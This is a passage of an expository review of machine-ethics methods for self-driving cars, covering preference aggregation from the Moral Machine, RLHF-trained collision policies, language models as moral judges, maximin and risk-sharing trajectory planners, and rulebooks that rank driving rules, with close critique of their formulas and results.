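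A separate test using simulated voters with known true weights gives some idea of how well the individual models fit. With 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models picked the correct group winner among five options in 84.3% of cases with 10 features and 74.6% with 20. The Moral Machine supplies half as many comparisons per voter and has more features.

The researchers concede that 14 answers may be too few, and cite later work that improves predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. They also describe a similar system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The method seems to work better with informed people who answer many questions than with a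 crowd who answer a few.

The features used to describe the dilemmas are a larger problem for driving. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should count at all in deciding who lives, and they note that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. Respondents chose which group would certainly die. They were not asked to compare risks, such as a 0.3 chance of injury to one person and a 0.2 chance to another, as a real planner must.

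Linear weights also allow many small losses to outweigh a large one. If the death of a person lowers utility by 2 and the death of a cat by 0.3, the car will kill a person to save seven cats. Few respondents are likely to agree with this, but a linear model cannot represent a rule that puts a person before any number of cats. The researchers chose linear utilities partly because they needed to fit more than a million models, which linearity makes feasible.

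The system is meant only as a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not resolve it. Designers could add legal or ethical principles over time and use the vote only where those principles do not apply. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reexamines the voting rule. It treats people's preferences as evidence about what is right and searches for rules whose results come as close as possible to an approximate ethical truth.

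### Lessons from kidney allocation

Conitzer's group tested the method on a different problem, kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap kidneys. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues first asked 100 participants to each name four attributes that an allocation policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age as relevant 80 times and as irrelevant 10 times, but the instructions had mentioned it as an example. The researchers kept the three most popular categories: age, drinking habits and other health problems.

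They then asked 289 other people to choose between every pair of eight patient profiles, 28 choices each. People picked the young, healthy patient who rarely drank in 94.0% of that profile's comparisons. The researchers turned the choices into weights and used them in simulated exchanges, but only to break ties between solutions that achieved the maximum number of transplants. Given the order of the profiles, the exact weights made little difference in these simulations.

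This suggests that car designers can limit what the public decides by first asking which features are acceptable and then using learned preferences only to break ties left by a more important goal. The reassuring result about exact weights probably does not apply to a cost function, because a tie-breaker needs only a ranking, while a planner that trades risk against delay would change its behaviour whenever the ratio of the weights changed.

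In a later study from the group, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) question the form of the model. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney, and ten of them applied thresholds or otherwise gave a feature uneven weight across its range. A driver who ignores tiny risks but refuses any risk above some limit reasons the same way, and a model with a single weight on risk cannot reproduce that reasoning.

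Some interviewees simplified hard comparisons by discarding most of the features, and others awarded points for favourable attributes. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements. Keswani and colleagues, who had also studied response stability over ten sessions in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), conclude that models which assume stable, linear preferences miss part of how people decide. Twenty interviews are enough to show that these habits exist, but not how common each one is. A system could predict many of a person's choices correctly while misrepresenting the reasons for them.

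### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train a driving policy on moral preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique developers use to adjust chatbots to people's preferences. Its module takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right.

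Training begins with pairs. Human raters see two trajectories and say which is more ethically appropriate. A neural network, the reward model, gives each trajectory a score R, and the researchers adjust it until the scores fit the raters' answers under the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the same idea with a slightly different curve. A second network, the policy, then learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The learned score makes up 70% of that reward, and built-in safety terms make up the rest.

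The formula estimates how reliably people prefer one option, not how much better that option is. Noothigattu and colleagues made this point about the kidney study. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that the young patient's transplant is worth nine times as much. Similarly, nearly everyone would rather the car scratched one parked vehicle than two, so the formula would produce a large gap in reward for a trivial difference in harm.

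Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the count of pedestrians in each direction. A written codebook gave the correct answer for each scenario under two theories. The utilitarian answer was the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer was always to keep course. The policy learned this easily, and the researchers treat that result only as a check that the training software works.

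Under the utilitarian condition, the policy trained with human feedback matched the casualty-minimising answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A policy that always swerved left would match it in half of the full set. According to the researchers, the trained policy sacrificed the car's occupants instead of minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, because the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked redirecting harm onto others. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained directly on the simulated environment's reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

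The contrast between the two figures is less striking than it looks, partly because accuracy here means agreement with the casualty-minimising labels. If raters do not want to minimise casualties, their feedback will lower the score even when training works perfectly. The figures also may not be comparable. A single score on the 40-scenario test set could be 90.0% (36 correct) or 92.5% (37 correct), but not 90.3%. With only 40 scenarios, a measured accuracy of 42.5% is also compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 58%.

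The pattern of errors may also have another explanation. The policy trained with feedback never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, but it did swerve right. A dislike of redirecting harm would not by itself explain that difference. The researchers deny that the behaviour is an artefact of model failure, but their training curves show the reward model fitting noise in the preferences while the true casualty measure got worse. Both a dislike of redirecting harm and model failure may have contributed, and the published results do not separate them.

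All the preference feedback came from two people, whom the researchers recruited from a college population because they had no training in the relevant ethical theories. Two people cannot support a conclusion about what humans prefer. If the public were evenly divided over self-sacrifice, two people chosen at random would both favour it a quarter of the time. Their agreement could also come from a shared background rather than a common human intuition, and if they disagree, there is no majority. The reward model therefore keeps the individual mistakes that Conitzer and colleagues hoped to remove by combining people's judgements.

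Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their finding to the two raters, although they conclude in the abstract that the technique learns ethics "as humans live it". The study does show how a reward model can transfer a few people's preferences, or the noise in them, to the behaviour of a simulated car. The researchers also removed braking from the available actions, which limits the study's relevance to driving because a car that cannot stop in time can still slow down.

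### Language models as judges

Collecting human verdicts is slow, and some researchers now use large language models to apply moral and legal principles to driving. The models can process rules and scenes described in ordinary language, which removes the main reason for reducing a dilemma to a short list of features. Their judgements may still differ from people's.

Two studies use crash dilemmas to compare language models' moral choices with people's. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains models further on either self-interested or moral preferences and compares their choices with those of Moral Machine respondents. In early tests the models often refused to answer, because their developers had trained them to avoid such questions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generates 10,000 dilemmas that vary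 nine factors, including age, gender and social status. For each factor, it calculates how much a model's choice changes, on average, when only that factor changes. It then measures how far the resulting profile of nine values is from the average human profile. This distance measures resemblance to the average respondent, so a model that reproduced a common prejudice would score better than one that lacked it.

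Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KnowVal*, use a learned value model to choose trajectories in ordinary driving. Their system stores traffic laws, defensive-driving advice and ethical norms as a network of linked clauses. It retrieves the 16 clauses most relevant to the scene, generates 20 candidate trajectories and predicts what would follow from each. For each clause the value model then gives a trajectory a score s between −1, a violation, and 1, compliance. The total is a weighted average:

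Score = (s₁ + 0.7 s₂ + 0.7² s₃ + … + 0.7¹⁵ s₁₆) / Z

where Z is the sum of the weights. The first clause accounts for about 30% of the total and the fifth for about 7%. The position of a clause depends on its relevance to the scene, so a serious ethical breach can count for little if the retrieval step places the norm low on the list.

When the researchers added this system to SimLingo, an existing driving model, the model's score on the simulated Bench2Drive test rose from 85.07 to 88.42 and its rate of successful runs from 67.27% to 69.03%. They also give examples of better conduct, such as slowing down at a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians. They point out that standard benchmarks do not measure such behaviour, so the higher scores are weak evidence of how well the value model judges.

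Xia and colleagues trained on what they call a human-preference dataset, which contains 160,000 pairs of a trajectory and a clause. Qwen-VL-Max, a model that interprets images and text, produced the initial scores, and people then corrected apparent errors. The data therefore record mainly one model's judgements of compliance, made under the researchers' instructions, and not the votes of a public. The argument that individual mistakes cancel out does not apply here, since one model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of labels.

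Other designers start from a moral tradition instead of a survey. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then reduced the keywords by hand to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety and moderation. The language model applied these principles to simulated motorway scenes, and the researchers reviewed the results and kept 135 as worked cases. At each step, the driving system retrieves the three cases with the most similar traffic layout and uses them to decide whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on.

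This system succeeded in 93.0%, 86.0% and 72.0% of runs in three increasingly difficult traffic settings, 8 to 25 percentage points more than the best competing system. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions without a collision, so the figures measure safety, not how well the car followed the ten principles.

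## Distributing risk fairly among road users

Most trips end without a collision, but every trip exposes people to some risk, and the car's speed and position affect who bears it. Some philosophers and engineers therefore think the main moral task in automated driving is to share that risk fairly, in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies. They use principles of justice to decide what is fair, unlike the learned models, which are based on people's judgements about cases.

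Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, compares risk with other things that societies distribute, such as money and donor organs. The amount of money or organs usually stays the same however people share it, but the total risk depends on which trajectory the car takes. A rule that makes risks more equal can therefore also increase the total risk.

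Commercial pressure makes it harder to distribute risk fairly. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that self-driving cars should minimise overall risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first. A carmaker could satisfy that preference by programming its cars to keep away from trucks and pass closer to cyclists, because only the trucks endanger the passengers.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

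The philosopher Derek Leben made an early proposal in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would accept for their society if they did not know their position in it. He argued that behind this "veil of ignorance" they would follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome for any person is least bad. Leben's algorithm estimates each person's probability of surviving each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest survival probability is highest.

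Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. The car can either brake in its lane and hit the pedestrians or swerve and hit a wall.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
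|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival under each action and picks the action for which that chance is higher. The pedestrians have a 0.05 chance if the car brakes, and the passenger has a 0.01 chance if it swerves, so the car brakes and hits the four pedestrians, although swerving would save nearly three more people on average. If these two chances were swapped, the car would swerve. A utilitarian algorithm, which maximizes the expected number of survivors, would swerve in both cases.

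Leben also added a rule for ties. If two actions have the same lowest value, the algorithm masks that value and compares the rest. If those are also equal, it chooses at random. Who is hit can depend on how masking is defined. Suppose that braking would hit four people and swerving would hit one, and that anyone hit has a 0.05 chance of survival while everyone else has a 0.99 chance. If the algorithm removes one person's value from each action, the next-lowest values are 0.05 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, so the car swerves. Economists call this version leximin. If the algorithm instead removes every 0.05 from both actions, only values of 0.99 remain, and the car chooses at random.

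One of several objections Leben considered is that chances of survival leave out how many years of life each person stands to lose. Designers could add a measure of life expectancy and quality of life, such as the one health services use, but each car would then need personal health data about everyone on the street. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that people might have to carry devices that transmit this data.

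Another objection is that maximin rewards people for taking fewer precautions. It favours whoever is least likely to survive, so a cyclist could gain priority by not wearing a helmet. Philosophical Disquisitions considers this incentive weak, because crash dilemmas are rare and precautions help in all other situations. That answer works for an algorithm used only in emergencies, but a planner that applied maximin on every trip and could detect helmets would regularly give more room to cyclists without them.

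### Would people behind the veil choose maximin?

Leben answers the complaint that hitting four people to spare one is counterintuitive by pointing out that any moral rule will have some counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2017) still argues that there is reason to reject the algorithm. One of Keeling's doubts is whether the people behind the veil are bargaining over primary goods, the things that Rawls's theory distributes and that people need whatever their plans in life. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival may not be, in which case Leben's bargainers are choosing among gambles on a primary good.

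Keeling's argument uses the Archimedean property, part of the standard theory of rational choice among gambles. Suppose outcome A is worse than B, and B is worse than C. The property implies that if the chance of A is small enough, a gamble that otherwise gives C is better than getting B for certain. People accept such a gamble when they drive to see a friend, running a tiny risk of death for a modest benefit. Someone who looked only at the worst possible outcome would refuse, however small the risk.

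In the example of the four pedestrians, a person with an equal chance of being any of the five people involved would have a 79% chance (3.97 / 5) of surviving if the car swerved and a 24% chance (1.19 / 5) if it braked. A self-interested person who wanted to live would therefore choose swerving. Leben could answer that people behind the veil should not assume an equal chance of occupying each position, but he relies on that assumption himself when he explains why they would care about the second-lowest value when the lowest values are tied.

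Leben defends maximin on broader grounds in *Ethics for Robots*. He argues that designers should judge an ethics algorithm by how well it solves the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, not by how closely it imitates human moral psychology. If he is right, a widespread intuition in favour of swerving does not refute maximin. The calculation above is harder to dismiss because it is based on the self-interest of the five people, not on moral intuitions.

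Ethical valence theory, which Evans, de Moura and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives each road user a moral claim on how the car behaves, rather than relying on the imagined bargain. Each claim has a valence, which represents its strength. A pedestrian might have a higher valence than a driver protected by a vehicle. The car combines these valences with the expected harm from each manoeuvre to find the manoeuvre that best answers the competing claims. The theory leaves the valences open so that the same software can represent different moral positions, so it doesn't specify how much more a pedestrian's claim should count.

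### A limit on risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp use maximin as one of several principles in their trajectory planner. The planner sorts the trajectories it samples into four levels of validity, then executes the one with the lowest cost-function value from the highest level that contains any. It waits behind a group of cyclists when overtaking would be too dangerous.

It samples in Frenet coordinates, which describe a position by its distance along a reference path, such as the middle of the lane, and its sideways distance from that path. The planner then estimates every road user's risk under every trajectory. The harm part of that estimate depends on each party's change of speed in a collision, for which the full formula is:

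Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of road users A and B, v_A and v_B are their speeds, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they collide. If a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg van meet head-on, each at 50 km/h, the angle is 180° and the collision speed is 100 km/h. The car's velocity changes by 62.5 km/h and the van's by 37.5 km/h. If the car instead runs into the back of the van at 50 km/h while the van is travelling at 40 km/h, the collision speed is 10 km/h and the car's velocity changes by about 6 km/h.

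Geisslinger and colleagues treated impacts on the left and right sides of a vehicle alike when they fitted the curve that estimates harm from these changes. Otherwise, the crash data would have biased the model against people in the front passenger seat.

A trajectory has a different probability of collision at each moment. The planner cannot simply add these up, because a near miss at 1.0 seconds and another at 1.1 seconds belong to the same possible crash. It therefore takes the highest value along the trajectory as the risk to a given road user:

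R(u) = max over time of p(u) × H(u)

where u is the trajectory, p the probability of collision and H the harm. The formula ignores how long the danger lasts. A car that drives beside a cyclist for three seconds gets the same risk value as a car that passes in one second, provided that their worst moments are equally dangerous.

The planner next compares risk with the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. For the car itself, it first combines the risks of colliding with different road users:

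R_combined = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

Two risks of 0.01 and 0.02 combine to 0.0298, slightly less than their sum. Geisslinger and colleagues combine risks this way only for the car, because the planner lacks the information to do it for other road users. It has little data, for instance, on the danger a cyclist faces from a bus around the corner.

The limit is one of several validity checks, alongside whether the car can physically follow the trajectory and whether it would collide with anything. The limit applies to each plan, which covers only a few seconds, so it does not cap the risk the car creates over a whole trip.

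Geisslinger and colleagues do not give a value for R_max. They note that authorities already set such limits implicitly, because a town's speed limit balances risk against traffic flow. The safety of human drivers could give a first indication of the value, but they expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine. An explicit number would let people debate how much risk they accept in return for mobility, but it would be only as meaningful as the risk estimates the planner compares with it.

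### Four principles in one formula

The limit removes dangerous trajectories, and four costs determine how to share the remaining risk. In the formulas below, n is the number of road users the planner considers, Rᵢ(u) is the risk to person i under trajectory u, and Hᵢ(u) is the estimated harm to that person in a collision.

The cost for overall risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle, is the average:

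J_B(u) = (R₁(u) + R₂(u) + … + Rₙ(u)) / n

For equality, the planner takes the difference in risk between every two road users and averages these differences:

J_E(u) = (sum of |Rᵢ(u) − Rⱼ(u)| over all pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The vertical bars mean that the difference counts as positive whichever risk is larger, and n(n − 1) / 2 is the number of pairs. The cost is 0 when everybody bears the same risk.

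The maximin cost uses harm alone and disregards probability:

J_M(u) = (largest Hᵢ(u))^γ

Risk is harm multiplied by a probability that is usually small, so harm is usually much larger than risk. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the maximin cost to a size comparable to risk. With γ = 10, for example, a harm of 0.6 becomes 0.006. Leben's version instead compares chances of survival, so it includes how likely each person is to die.

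The fourth cost covers responsibility:

J_R(u) = r₁R₁(u) + r₂R₂(u) + … + rₙRₙ(u)

Each rᵢ runs from 0, for someone with no responsibility for the danger, up to but not including 1. To check whether someone has broken a traffic rule, the planner calculates a reachable set, the area that the person could physically and legally reach by each moment. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's reachable set, the cyclist could get there only by breaking a rule, so the planner assigns the cyclist some responsibility for it. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small value because of the mass they bring into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues cite ethical valence theory for this point. A driver who follows another vehicle is also responsible for avoiding a rear-end collision.

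The combined cost is a weighted sum:

J_Risk(u) = w_B × (J_B(u) − J_R(u)) + w_E × J_E(u) + w_M × J_M(u)

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set the importance of overall risk, equality and maximin. Responsibility has a minus sign because it reduces the weight of a responsible person's risk. The preprint has J_B where J_R should be, so overall risk would cancel out of the formula. The surrounding explanation shows that the researchers meant J_R.

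A second problem remains after this correction. The preprint divides J_B by the number of road users but does not divide J_R. Together, the terms for overall risk and responsibility therefore count person i's risk as

w_B × Rᵢ × (1/n − rᵢ)

With five road users, 1/n is 0.2. If a cyclist who ran a red light is assigned a responsibility of 0.3, the bracket is −0.1, and these two terms fall as the cyclist's risk rises. This would reward the planner for endangering the cyclist, although Geisslinger and colleagues say that using the same weight w_B prevents this.

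Geisslinger recognises the danger in his thesis and describes it as equivalent to punishing the responsible person. There he divides the weight on responsibility by n, which changes the expression to

w_B × Rᵢ × (1 − rᵢ) / n

This is never negative because rᵢ is always below 1. The cyclist's risk then counts 70% as much as anyone else's in the overall total, and increasing it always makes the total worse.

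Averaging also changes the balance between safety and speed. If the only people in the scene are a cyclist with a risk of 0.002 and the car's passenger, whose risk is close to zero, J_B is 0.001. Adding eight people who face no risk lowers it to 0.0002. The comfort and mobility costs do not shrink in the same way, so on a busy street the cyclist's safety counts for less against the car's progress. Geisslinger and colleagues chose averages to keep the costs in the same range for any number of road users, but people who are in no danger arguably should not affect how much room the car gives the cyclist.

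### When the principles disagree

Geisslinger defends using several principles together by showing that each, used alone, can recommend an unattractive option. His thesis presents three hypothetical choices between options A and B, each affecting two people. The last column below is the sum of the costs for overall risk, equality and maximin, with γ and every weight set to 1.

| Option A: probability × harm for each person | Option B: probability × harm for each person | Favours A | Sum of the three costs |
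|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 1.0 and 0 × 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.6 | Overall risk | A 1.75, B 0.90 |
| 1 × 1.0 and 1 × 1.0 | 0.1 × 0.1 and 0 × 0 | Equality | A 2.00, B 0.115 |
| 1 × 0.6 and 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 and 0.5 × 1.0 | Maximin | A 1.25, B 1.50 |

Geisslinger suggests that many people would find option B more intuitive in both choices. In the first, A concentrates severe danger on one person for a slightly lower total. In the second, A injures both people as badly as possible, which at least treats them equally. Adding the costs selects B in both.

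In the third case, A makes serious injury certain for both people, while B gives each a 50% chance of escaping unharmed and a 50% chance of a worse injury. The sum still favors A. Raising γ does not change this, because a harm of 1.0 raised to any power is still 1.0, while the harm of 0.6 shrinks. With γ and the other two weights set to 1, the planner would choose B only if the maximin weight were below 0.375. Combining several principles therefore does not guarantee that they correct each other.

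Equal weights can also lead to a result that no one would welcome. Suppose the car's passenger faces a risk of 0.004 under either of two trajectories, while a cyclist faces 0.001 under the first and 0.003 under the second. The possible harms, comfort and travel time are the same.

| Trajectory | Average risk | Difference in risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.0055 |
| Second | 0.0035 | 0.001 | 0.0045 |

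The planner picks the second trajectory, which triples the cyclist's risk and helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a familiar objection to valuing equality for its own sake. It happens because raising the lowest risk among n people by d adds d/n to the average risk but reduces the average difference in risk by 2d/n. Designers can prevent levelling down by giving equality at most half the weight of overall risk. If the person with the lowest risk is also partly responsible for the danger, the weight on equality must be lower still.

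### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenes for comparing planners. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. Together they covered towns, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China.

The researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk. They left responsibility out of the ethical planner and gave its other principles equal weights. The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the test could not show whether a discount for responsibility encourages people to behave better, or how it affects those who do not.

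Nearly all the risks were close to zero under every planner, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values separately for the car, all other road users, and vulnerable road users. The selfish and ethical planners, which both considered risk, lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner kept the car's risk at about the same level as the selfish one and considerably reduced the risk to others, especially vulnerable road users. It shifted some risk to the car, but this increase was smaller than the reduction for vulnerable road users. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the other groups because collisions injure them more severely.

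The results for injuries in simulated accidents were weaker. Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm from all collisions in the 2,000 scenarios and found broadly the same pattern, except that the harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

This weakens the case for the planner. The ethical planner chooses trajectories with low estimated risks, so low estimated risks mainly confirm that the optimisation works. Simulated injuries are a more independent check, and they showed no clear advantage over selfish driving for the people the planner is meant to protect most. A larger set of accidents might reveal one. Levelling down is also hard to detect from the 100 highest risks, because it raises the risks of people who were relatively safe.

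Other researchers can repeat the test with the open-source code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, which includes settings for all three planners. A full run of the scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. The Technical University of Munich, where the group developed the planner, announced that researchers would next test it on the road in the university's research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

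### Risk from each road user's perspective

A planner can share risk fairly only if it estimates each person's risk correctly. In a February 2026 study, Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise earlier planners, including Geisslinger's, for calculating risk only from the car's perspective and so missing differences in injury and knowledge between road users.

The criticism is only partly fair to the Munich planner, which calculates a separate change in speed for each party and uses a different injury curve for people not enclosed in a vehicle. But the planner does not consider what other people know about the car, such as whether it is in another driver's blind spot, the example that motivates the study.

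To include this, Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate two risks for every other road user o. R^(e←o) is the risk of a collision from the car's perspective, and R^(o←e) is the risk of the same collision from the other person's. The car's planner works out both, since it cannot read anyone else's mind. It assumes that others expect the car to follow roughly its planned path, with more or less uncertainty around it. At each time step, the collective risk cost is

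J_c = w / (2N) × sum of γ × (R^(e←o) + R^(o←e))

The sum runs over all N other road users and every moment in the plan. The weight w balances risk against staying on the reference path at the reference speed. γ, here a discount and not an exponent, can make later risks count less. The egoistic cost uses only the first kind of risk and the altruistic cost only the second.

The 683 scenarios also came from CommonRoad: 547 at a T-junction, 71 at a merging point and 65 recorded on an American highway. The researchers ran each scenario seven times. They ran the egoistic planner once, because it does not account for what other people know, and the collective and altruistic planners three times each, with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements.

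This uncertainty affected how the car merged. When the others could predict the car well, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. When they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second. Considering others did not always slow the car down. With the collective planner, the car travelled an average of 94.2 metres per merging scenario with low uncertainty and 91.6 metres with high uncertainty, compared with 92.6 metres for the egoistic planner.

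The collective planner's total risk never exceeded the egoistic planner's in any setting, and its advantage was largest when uncertainty was low. The altruistic planner reduced other people's risks to the lowest levels at the T-junction, but in the other scenarios it did not consistently reduce them much further than the collective planner did.

These results support counting everyone's risk, but they do not test a principle of fair distribution. The collective cost adds up risks and has no term for equality or for the worst-off person. Minimizing it would impose a large risk on one cyclist if that reduced the combined risk to several drivers by slightly more.

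The study also does not fully test its motivating example. The researchers gave everyone in a scenario the same level of uncertainty about what the car would do, because varying it by person would have required too many simulations. A driver with a clear view of the car therefore had the same uncertainty as one with the car in the blind spot. Models that estimate how well a particular person can predict the car's behavior are still at an early stage, and without one the planner cannot distinguish between these two drivers.

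Other designers include risk in training instead of calculating a cost for each trajectory on the road. Li and Okhrin (2025) use safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to achieve its driving goals while keeping a separate cost low. Their cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, and they intend it to protect vulnerable road users in routine and emergency manoeuvres. Training can save calculation on the road, but it makes the moral weights harder to adjust. An engineer who discovers levelling down in the Munich planner can halve the weight on equality and run the same scene again. With a trained agent, the engineer has to change the cost, retrain the agent and check whether its behaviour has changed as intended.

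## Ranking the rules a car must follow

In a weighted cost function, a large enough time saving can outweigh extra danger to a cyclist. Some engineers want to prevent such trade-offs for the most important driving rules, so they rank the rules instead of weighting them.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the parts maker Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of driving rules arranged by priority, each with a measure of how badly the car breaks it. The rules can come from traffic law, ethics, local custom or passengers' comfort. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) presents rulebooks as a way to choose the "lesser evil" when a car cannot obey every traffic rule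 at once.

### Measuring how badly a car breaks a rule

A designer could write a speed limit as a rule with two values, 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation. But if the car had to exceed the limit for a good reason, this rule would treat 46 km/h and 100 km/h alike. Censi and colleagues instead define a rule as a function

r: Ξ → ℝ₊

which gives every possible outcome x a number r(x) that is zero or positive. Ξ is the set of outcomes, and an outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road as well as the car's own trajectory. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation.

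For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or multiplying that time by the most by which the car exceeds it. If the car can cover a stretch of road in 10 seconds at 50 km/h or in about 7 seconds at 70 km/h, the faster option is better on the first measure (7 against 10) but much worse on the second (7 × 25 = 175 against 10 × 5 = 50).

Such measures matter because Censi and colleagues don't treat any trajectory as infeasible. A planner with too many hard constraints can run out of permitted trajectories, whereas a rulebook ranks even catastrophic outcomes, so the car can always look for the least bad one. A rule that only forbids collisions would give no guidance once a collision was certain, so the group suggests measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This energy rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 50 to 25 km/h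 before impact cuts it by about three quarters.

However, the measure is a total, so an impact that transfers 3,000 joules to one person scores better than one that transfers 1,000 joules to each of four people. Ranking the rules does not settle how to share harm among people. A designer who favours maximin would have to build it into the measure, for instance by counting only the energy transferred to the person who receives the most, which would reverse the result.

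### From ranked rules to ranked outcomes

Formally, a rulebook is a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩, where R is a finite set of rules and ≤ is a preorder on them. In a preorder, every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if r₁ ranks at least as high as r₂, and r₂ at least as high as r₃, then r₁ ranks at least as high as r₃. A preorder lets the designer rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave them incomparable.

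The order on rules produces an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y, written x ≲ y, if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks worse than y does, y breaks some more important rule worse than x does. If x is at least as good as y but not vice versa, x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable, and the rulebook leaves the choice to the manufacturer.

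Censi and colleagues proved that the resulting order on outcomes is also a preorder, so preferences cannot be circular. If braking is better than swerving, and swerving is better than keeping course, then keeping course cannot be better than braking.

If the designer ranks all the rules from most to least important, with no ties, the result is a lexicographic order, in which a rule counts only when the outcomes tie on every higher rule. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If two outcomes score (0, 3, 9) and (0, 4, 0) on three rules, with the most important rule first and lower scores better, the first outcome ranks higher. They tie on the first rule and the first outcome is better on the second, so the third rule is never used.

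### Four ways past an obstacle

In the group's main example, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. The obstacle blocks trajectory *a*. Trajectory *b* stays in the lane but passes close to the obstacle, while *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary and leave a proper gap. For simplicity, three of the four rules take only the values 0 and 1.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
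|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule on blockage is the most important and the rule on path length the least. The rules on lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and the designer has not ranked either of these two above the other.

This settles four of the six pairs. Trajectories *b*, *c* and *d* are all better than *a* because they avoid the blockage, and no other rule can outweigh that. Trajectory *c* is better than *d* because the two differ only in length. But *b* is incomparable with both *c* and *d*. It is better on lane keeping and worse on clearance, and path length cannot decide between them because it ranks below both rules.

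Adding one priority determines the order of the remaining pairs. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car stays in its lane. If clearance outranks lane keeping, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the boundary. Even without this priority, the partial ranking excludes *a* and *d*, since each has a better alternative.

Censi and colleagues ran both versions on the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as an obstacle. They replaced the two-valued clearance rule with max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the smallest sideways gap and C₀ is the gap the car should leave. The planned path stayed within the lane in one case and crossed the boundary in the other, as the ranking required.

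### Double lines and collisions at fault

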